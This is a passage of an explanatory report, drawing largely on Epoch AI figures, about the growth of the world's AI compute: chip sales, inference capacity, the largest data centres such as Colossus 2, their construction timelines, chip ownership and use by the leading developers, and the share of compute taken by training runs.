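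In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier but delivered 2.9 times as much computing power, because Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, had largely replaced the Hopper generation. The H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. After four quarters of sales, Blackwell chips made up about a third of the world's stock.

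Including the other makers changes this result only a little. Across the whole table, the number of chips sold grew by a factor of 1.2 between those two quarters, and their average speed by a factor of 2.4. Without Amazon, whose numbers Epoch AI later cut, the factors are 1.1 and 2.5.

Part of the improvement in Nvidia's chips came from making them bigger. Each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of processor silicon, where a Hopper chip has one. Nvidia shipped no more chips than the year before, but the number of pieces of silicon in them grew by a factor of 1.8, so it needed far more silicon from its suppliers. The computing power of each piece grew by a factor of 1.6. The chips' combined rated power grew by a factor of 1.9, so customers needed almost twice as much electricity for them as for the previous year's chips. At the average prices in Epoch AI's table, buyers spent 1.7 times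 as much.

### Whether growth is still slowing

New chip generations raise the speed of the average chip in jumps, so growth in added compute should rise when a generation arrives and fall before the next one. This makes a real slowdown hard to distinguish from a gap between generations.

Nvidia and Google are the only two makers with figures from before 2024. Year-on-year growth in their combined sales fell from 5.9× in the first quarter of 2024 to 2.6× in the third, then recovered to about 3.1× in each of the first three quarters of 2025, as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. On these figures, the slowdown after the 2023 surge was over by the middle of 2024.

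The 2.5× figure, which also covers later quarters, is lower than the January table's 2.7× for 2024 to September 2025. This suggests that growth slowed afterwards, although data revisions could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 but says that it is not statistically significant. With only about ten quarters of data, one strong or weak product launch can change the estimated trend, so the test would miss a modest slowdown.

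Epoch AI also suggests that the slowdown may be a temporary lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Its most recent figures therefore come from late in the Blackwell generation, when growth depends mainly on selling more chips rather than more powerful ones. If the lull fully explains the slowdown, growth should pick up once Nvidia records Rubin sales. If, after several quarters of those sales, additions are still growing less than 2.5× a year, the case for a lasting slowdown will be much stronger.

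Broadcom's TPU shipments seem to point the other way. They doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If world additions in the second quarter were 6 million to 7 million H100e, as the trend implies, the extra 1 million H100e from TPUs raised them by about 15%. Growth of 2.5× a year requires additions to rise about 26% per quarter, so this one product line supplied more than half of the increase needed to stay on the trend.

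The doubling is less striking when compared with the previous year. According to Epoch AI's January table, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined 0.8 million H100e. The roughly 800,000 that Broadcom shipped a year later had 2.5 times the computing power, so the computing power of TPU shipments grew at the same rate as the world's additions. The jump in the third quarter of 2026 looks more like a recovery from a weak second quarter, followed by the same kind of switch to faster chips that lifted Nvidia in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that the doubling helped to produce the 2.5× trend, so it isn't separate evidence against a slowdown.

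Broadcom's accounts suggest somewhat faster growth than the TPU estimates do. Its AI chip revenue in the fiscal third quarter of 2026 was $16.7 billion, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. The revenue includes sales to other customers, which could explain the difference, but the estimate for TPUs in 2025 may also have been too high. Broadcom's Tan has said the AI business might double again in 2027. AI chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so doubling revenue would mean about 2.6 times as much computing power.

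Spending by the hyperscalers implies a slightly lower figure. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and that they planned similar growth for 2026. If computing power per dollar also improves at its historical rate of 30% a year, total computing power grows about 2.2× a year (1.7 × 1.3). Growth was faster than that in 2025 because the switch to Blackwell improved computing power per dollar by more than 30%. Epoch AI's range for the near future was 2× to 3× a year.

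The figures suggest that additions are growing about 2.5× a year. There is no good evidence yet that growth has returned to its 2023 pace or slowed sharply.

### Capacity for running AI agents

All these growth rates use H100e, a unit that leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates AI hardware on both, as well as on arithmetic.

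The relative importance of the three changes as a model handles a request. The model first reads the whole input, which can include a long document or the record of an agent's earlier steps. Arithmetic speed usually determines how long this takes, because the chips process many words at once. Memory speed matters more once the model starts writing, because for every new token (a word or part of a word) the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Those stored results grow with the length of the text, and an agent can accumulate a lot of text during a long task.

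A simplified example shows how much memory and links can matter. Suppose that a chip spends 20% of its time on arithmetic, 50% on reading memory and 30% on waiting for other chips, with no overlap between them. A new chip with arithmetic 2.5 times as fast, but the same memory and links, cuts the total time to

0.20 ÷ 2.5 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.88,

which makes it only 1.14 times as fast overall. If its memory is also 2.5 times as fast and its links ten times as fast, the total falls to

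0.20 ÷ 2.5 + 0.50 ÷ 2.5 + 0.30 ÷ 10 = 0.31,

and the chip is 3.2 times as fast. Both versions count as 2.5 times the original in H100e.

Li combined this index with the chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agent work. At that rate, capacity doubles every 5.5 months, while 8-bit computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year, doubles every 8.7 months. The average H100e in the later fleet could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as one in the earlier fleet (4.6 ÷ 2.6), because newer hardware had improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic speed.

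Epoch AI separately estimated capacity in tokens. It modelled how long chips take to process inputs and generate outputs, allowed for two common methods of speeding up the work, and adjusted the results to match SemiAnalysis's measurements of real hardware. The world's chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second for a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The range is wide because requests vary in length, and longer texts take more memory and time. By this method, global inference capacity more than triples each year, faster than 8-bit computing power has grown since 2024 but slower than Li's 4.6×.

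The choice of workload therefore affects the growth rate as well as the total. Li's result covers only one year, and part of it probably reflects the spread of systems such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which connect many more chips at high speed than earlier servers did. A company gains most from such a change when it first replaces its older servers, so growth of 4.6× a year may not last even if chip sales keep growing at the same pace. The 2.5× trend in 8-bit computing power remains the better guide to growth in training capacity, but the number of AI agents that the world's chips could run has recently grown much faster than that.

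## The largest single data centres

The world's AI compute is spread across many sites. The largest at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). By Epoch AI's estimate, it held almost 1.5 million H100e, which is roughly 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they share a chip owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometres.

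### When the size of one site matters

The size of a single site matters most for training, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. If every chip in Colossus 2 worked on one model for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, the run would total

1.475 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^28 FLOP,

or about 20 times the training compute of Grok 4. This is a rough ceiling on what a developer could train in one place that quickly. Real runs will be smaller. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and every developer also needs chips for experiments and inference.

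Inference depends far less on the size of a site. A few racks can hold a large model and answer requests without using the rest of the building, so ten sites with 100,000 H100e each can serve about as many users as one site with 1,000,000.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After each step, the sites exchange their corrections to the parameters, average them and continue from the same point. The heaviest traffic, between chips that hold different parts of one copy, stays within each site. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each correction takes two bytes and a step lasts ten seconds. Each of two sites must then send the other 2 trillion bytes per step, or 200 gigabytes per second if the transfer overlaps with the next calculations. That is less than a quarter of what Nvidia's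 connection between H100s can carry for a single chip. The sites can also exchange corrections less often, which reduces traffic but may make training less effective.

Epoch AI says that training across campuses is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below the scale of the leading models. Companies are preparing for more of it. Microsoft is building its Fairwater data centres to work as an interconnected system, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. The Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together hold about 1.2 million H100e, more than any single site except Colossus 2.

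A company's largest site can also be much smaller than the fleet it uses for one purpose. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips across three states. Those chips amounted to about 660,000 H100e, while the largest single site at the time had 370,000.

### How outsiders measure a site

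Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Epoch AI also estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. It counts the cooling units, measures their fans and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

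Dividing the IT power by a chip's rated power and the usual overheads then gives the number of chips. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 103 megawatts of IT power, according to its developer, Crusoe. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, the result is

103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 49,000 chips,

or about 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure for the first building is 127,000.

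Other evidence can correct these estimates. Air-quality permits list the number and size of backup generators, although some of the newest sites have much less backup power than they need at full load. Companies sometimes disclose chip counts, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2 in the filing for its share sale. Infrared video from drones can show which buildings are giving off heat.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so this match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building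 of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling units, so Epoch AI relies on permits and statements for those.

An accurate power figure can still give a wrong compute estimate if Epoch AI has assumed the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 a new estimate of the chip mix at a Huawei site in Wuhu cut the site's estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated power fell by only 1%.

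In March 2026 the database covered about 26% of the world's AI compute. By December 3 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing compute is probably in smaller sites, which have little bearing on which data centre is the largest. The database could be missing a large site outside the United States, but the known foreign sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

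### Growth from 2019 to early 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of large AI systems. It uses public data on about 500 systems that began operating between January 2019 and February 2025. Each was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. Together they held an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute. To measure growth at the top, the researchers fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

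| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power (16-bit) | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Computing power per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |

The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by about 1.6× a year, which together increased computing power by about 2.5× a year. Speed per chip rose faster than the 1.38× a year for AI chips in general (measured in 16-bit arithmetic), probably because the leading systems use the newest chips. Cost and electrical power grew more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips delivered more computation per dollar and per watt.

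The average covers a period when the lead passed from public systems to company ones. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times the computing power. The leading company systems grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for the leading public ones. Companies now build all the largest sites, so their rate is the better guide to growth after March 2025.

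### The record since August 2024

Epoch AI's later data follow only the single largest site, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. With the latest revisions, the record runs as follows:

| Date | Largest site | Chip owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
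| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data up to May 2026, shows the record doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. From the first row of the table to the last, the record grew 18-fold in a little under 28 months, a doubling time of 6.6 months.

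This looks faster than the 2.5× yearly growth in the world's additions, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The record has changed only about ten times, and each change depends on when one company finished a few buildings. Epoch AI refitted the trend 1,000 times, randomly varying the sizes and dates within their likely errors, and the middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

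The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Because the record for computing power has grown 3.3× a year, computing power per watt has risen by about 40% a year, the same as the improvement in leading chips.

The June 2026 version of this record also ranked Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio first twice, the second time in May, with 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now estimates that the site had 419,000 that month. Much of Prometheus consists of chips in weatherproof tents. The tents looked finished from above, but infrared drone video in late August showed heat coming from the vents of only four of the six tents beside one gas power plant, and all the tents further north did not yet have power.

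The state of the main sites at the end of November 2026, with their projected full size, was:

| Site | User | H100e | IT power | Projected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1.8 million in early 2027 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Complete |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.7 million in early 2028 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1.2 million in mid-2028 |
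| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Under construction | – | 5.2 million in late 2029 |

New Carlisle needs 26% more power than Abilene but has 20% less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips are less efficient than Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Some of these figures are more certain than others. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's filing accounts for at least 440,000 chips at that site, or about 1.1 million H100e. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the last two opened on November 1, based on the pace of earlier ones, so only 764,000 H100e are confirmed there. The Prometheus figure also rests on an assumption, that two gas plants were fully running by the end of November.

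### Construction times and delays

To measure construction speed, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing, the first operation of chips and the moment when the whole site reaches a gigawatt, including cooling. Its timelines imply the following for four of the sites:

| Site | Clearing began | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
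| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | 42 | Not reached |

SpaceXAI saved time at Colossus 2 by starting with an existing building and placing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. It was faster still at Colossus 1, where it filled a disused appliance factory with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. New sites on empty land take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's first release.

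Several of the dates used to calculate these times are assumptions. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI treats a building as operational 150 days after its roof is complete, if its power and cooling equipment is in place. The rule worked for the first seven buildings at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI had marked as running in June 2025. In October the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, roughly what those buildings would hold. At Prometheus, a roof was much weaker evidence of operation because the tents had no electricity.

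Comparing Epoch AI's projections from June 2026 with its latest estimates shows how quickly such schedules can change:

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 | Reached in June 2026 |
| Abilene | 1.0 million in November 2026 | Unchanged |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 in June 2026 | Reached in October 2026 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million in October 2026 | July 2027 |
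| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million in November 2027 | Projected size cut to 2.3 million |
| Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 5.2 million in late 2029 |

Two of the six data centres kept to schedule, one slipped by four months and another by nine, and the plans for the two largest changed much more in size or date. Hyperion's later date is for a larger planned site, so part of it may still open in 2028.

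Companies' own dates have a similar record. Microsoft announced that Fairwater Wisconsin would open in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*, and Epoch AI estimates that it opened in April. The site's fourth building has slipped further, from late 2027 in Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) to a current estimate of the second quarter of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft has taken over an adjacent 900-megawatt project.

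Opening dates a few months away are therefore fairly reliable for buildings that already have roofs, but dates two years away are more likely to slip than to move earlier. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected growth to pause after Colossus 2 and return to the seven-month trend around the end of 2027, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were due to open. Both sites have since fallen behind that schedule.

### The projection for 2030

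Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. If the trends continue, the largest system would have 2 million chips, hardware worth $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Its 16-bit speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s would equal that of about 20 million H100s, as much as the world's stock at the end of 2025.

So far the largest site is ahead of this path. The third column below applies the study's growth rates to the first Colossus for the 21 months to the end of November 2026:

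| Quantity | Colossus 1, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 460,000 | 580,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $22 billion | $32 billion | $200 billion |
| Power of whole site | 0.3 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.7 GW | 9 GW |
| H100e | 0.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 20 million |

The figures for Colossus 2 are based on three assumptions: each chip provides 2.5 H100e, hardware costs $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power (Epoch AI's standard figure), and total power is 1.4 times IT power.

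The largest site due in the first half of 2028 would also keep up with the study's projected growth. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million H100e and 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in the second quarter. The site would need about 3 gigawatts including cooling, and its hardware would cost about $59 billion. Working backwards from the 2030 projection at the study's growth rates gives 3.2 million H100e, 2.3 gigawatts and $55 billion for June 2028.

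Growth between Colossus 2 and Fairwater Wisconsin would still be slower than in the past two years, at about 2.2× a year in computing power and 1.5× in electrical power. At those rates, the largest site in June 2030 would have roughly 22 million H100e and draw 6 to 7 gigawatts. It would reach the study's projected computing power on time, using less electricity than the study expected. However, this calculation depends heavily on Fairwater Wisconsin, and Epoch AI considers its power estimate for that site more speculative than most. If the site's completion slipped by another six months, the same method would give only about 11 million H100e.

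No site now under construction comes close to the projection's 9 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, that site would reach full size in late 2029 with 2.1 gigawatts of IT power and 5.2 million H100e, less than half of what the study's trend implies for that date. This is weak evidence about 2030, because Epoch AI only lists projects that have broken ground and generally looks two to three years ahead, so the largest site in 2030 may not be on its list yet.

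Construction speed is a stronger reason for doubt. Colossus 2 added about a gigawatt of IT power in its first 13 months of operation. A 9-gigawatt site needs at least 6.4 gigawatts of IT power. If its first chips started running at the beginning of 2029, the builder would have to add capacity about four times as fast as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2 to finish by June 2030. A single 9-gigawatt campus by that date therefore looks unlikely, even if the projections for chips and computing power prove roughly right.

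The largest training run may not need that much power. Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Pilz and colleagues also expected power to be the tightest limit, and suggested that companies would respond by splitting training runs across several sites. The largest training cluster could then keep growing after growth at the largest single site had slowed.

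## Which companies own and use the compute, and for what

Large AI developers spread their work over many sites and often rent the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Cloud companies buy the chips, run the data centres and rent out the capacity, often under multi-year contracts. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents is listed under Microsoft in a table of owners and under OpenAI in a table of users, so adding the two tables together would count it twice.

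### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the five hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres) held 71% of the stock of delivered AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
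| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% |

Google owns the most AI compute because of its own TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the stock. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and AI developers such as SpaceXAI, hold much of the rest.

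Each company's share of Nvidia's chips is the hardest part to estimate. Nvidia tells investors that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not break this down by company. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates, which attribute about 21% of that revenue to Microsoft and 11% to Meta, and checks them against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a year of heavy investment in AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

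The ownership figure was previously about two-thirds. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips that it had counted twice, the second time under "other" owners. Removing 1 million from a total of 21 million raises a 67% share to about 70%, so the correction could explain most of the difference between the earlier and current figures. The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. The trend may not last, since Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026.

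Hyperscalers rent out chips, supply them to their own AI laboratories and use them to run AI inside other products. Google and Meta, for example, use large models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI does not know which of the three uses takes the most compute.

### Estimating OpenAI's fleet from its power

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

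The conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. A megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. If two-thirds of that power went to GB200s and the rest to H100s, the gain was

1,300 × (⅔ × 1,210 + ⅓ × 690) ≈ 1.35 million H100e,

which brings the 386,000 of the year before to about 1.7 million.

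OpenAI did not say whether its gigawatt figures include power for cooling. If they do, the estimate of its 2025 fleet falls to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at 10%, because the technology industry more often quotes power without cooling and because the resulting fleet would be surprisingly small. OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e by December at that year's rental prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

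### The other four developers

Epoch AI has also estimated the compute of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These are its median figures in H100e:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
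| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 4.2× |

The evidence behind these rows varies in quality. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because almost all of its chips were in the two Colossus data centres, whose chip counts SpaceX has disclosed. Anthropic's figure is based on a leaked memo from OpenAI, a rival, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by about 865 H100e per megawatt, a low rate because roughly half of the power probably went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late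 in the year could explain the gap, but so could an error in the memo.

For Google DeepMind, the main uncertainty is how much of Google's compute it receives. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, since businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half:

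5.0 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so OpenAI's apparent lead over DeepMind is uncertain. Its lead over Anthropic is much more certain. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess, that about half of the company's working chips served its AI laboratory and the rest mostly ran its recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover any Chinese developer.

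No comparable table exists for the end of 2026, but the fleets have clearly grown. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use in mid-2026, even after SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A year of those payments is more than twice Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, and finds that the company's compute spending is growing 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

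In May 2026 some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. If OpenAI reaches 5.5 gigawatts and all the capacity it adds is GB200s, it will have about 6 million H100e. Its share of the world total would then rise to around 12%, from 9% a year earlier, if the total reaches the 50 million H100e implied by the trend in additions.

### Growing by taking a larger share

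A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share is rising:

growth of the developer's compute = growth of the world's stock × growth of the developer's share.

In 2025 the stock of delivered chips grew 2.9×, from 6.9 million to 20 million H100e. OpenAI's compute was equal to 5.6% of the stock at the start of the year and 8.7% at the end, so it grew 4.5× (2.9 × 1.55). The five developers' combined compute rose from about 21% of the stock to 31%.

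Their share of working chips was higher, at 38% if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, robotics and biology, among other things.

Developers' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's stock, because their share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the stock grows 3×. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the stock grows only 2.5× a year, which is closer to the recent trend in additions, the two would need all of the world's compute after 3.4 years.

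In practice growth would slow before then. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and would be unlikely to give up the chips they use to choose ads. Once a developer's share stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as the total stock. To keep its compute growing 4× a year then, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips.

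### Final training runs, experiments and inference

OpenAI's compute spending shifted sharply towards inference in 2025. Its spending on research compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion, a factor of 1.6, while inference spending rose from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion, a factor of about 4.5. The growth of OpenAI's total fleet is therefore a poor guide to how fast its research compute is growing. Anthropic still spent more on research and training than on inference in 2025.

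Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they sold shares to the public:

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
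| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of each released model and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, would take about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. The researchers then compared the total cost with spending one quarter earlier, because a company pays for training before it releases the model.

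MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because its research budget still includes the experiments behind them. The percentages are shares of spending. Training's share of actual operations is probably higher, because chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

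Developers spend this much on experiments because it is expensive to discover during a large run that a method does not work. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that a company needs to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long run. Larger fleets allow many more of these tests. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month.

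The boundary between research and inference is also becoming less clear. Researchers now use finished models as agents to write code and run experiments, and the chips that run those agents could reasonably count as either research or inference compute. At OpenAI, this use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

### The largest training run as a share of the world's compute

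The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Epoch AI summary that gives this figure may miss newer runs, since it still lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, although Colossus 2 overtook it in June 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.6 times Grok 4's total, for a 2026 model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

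Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate covers models that ranked among the five largest at release. The trend is well supported up to early 2025, but Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' later models. A rise of 2.6× from Grok 4 to the largest model of 2026 would be about half the 5× expected from one year on trend, so growth may already have slowed.

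Even the largest runs use very little of the world's capacity. If all 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 had worked on one model for 100 days, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, they would have performed

20 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Grok 4's training compute is about 0.7% of that, or half that share if measured against the same chips' 8-bit speed. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock 2.5×, the share doubles every year and reaches 100% after log₂(1 ÷ 0.0073) ≈ 7.1 years, in early 2033. Starting instead from a largest run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and an expected stock of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the share begins at 0.8% and reaches 100% near the end of 2033.

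The date is sensitive to both growth rates:

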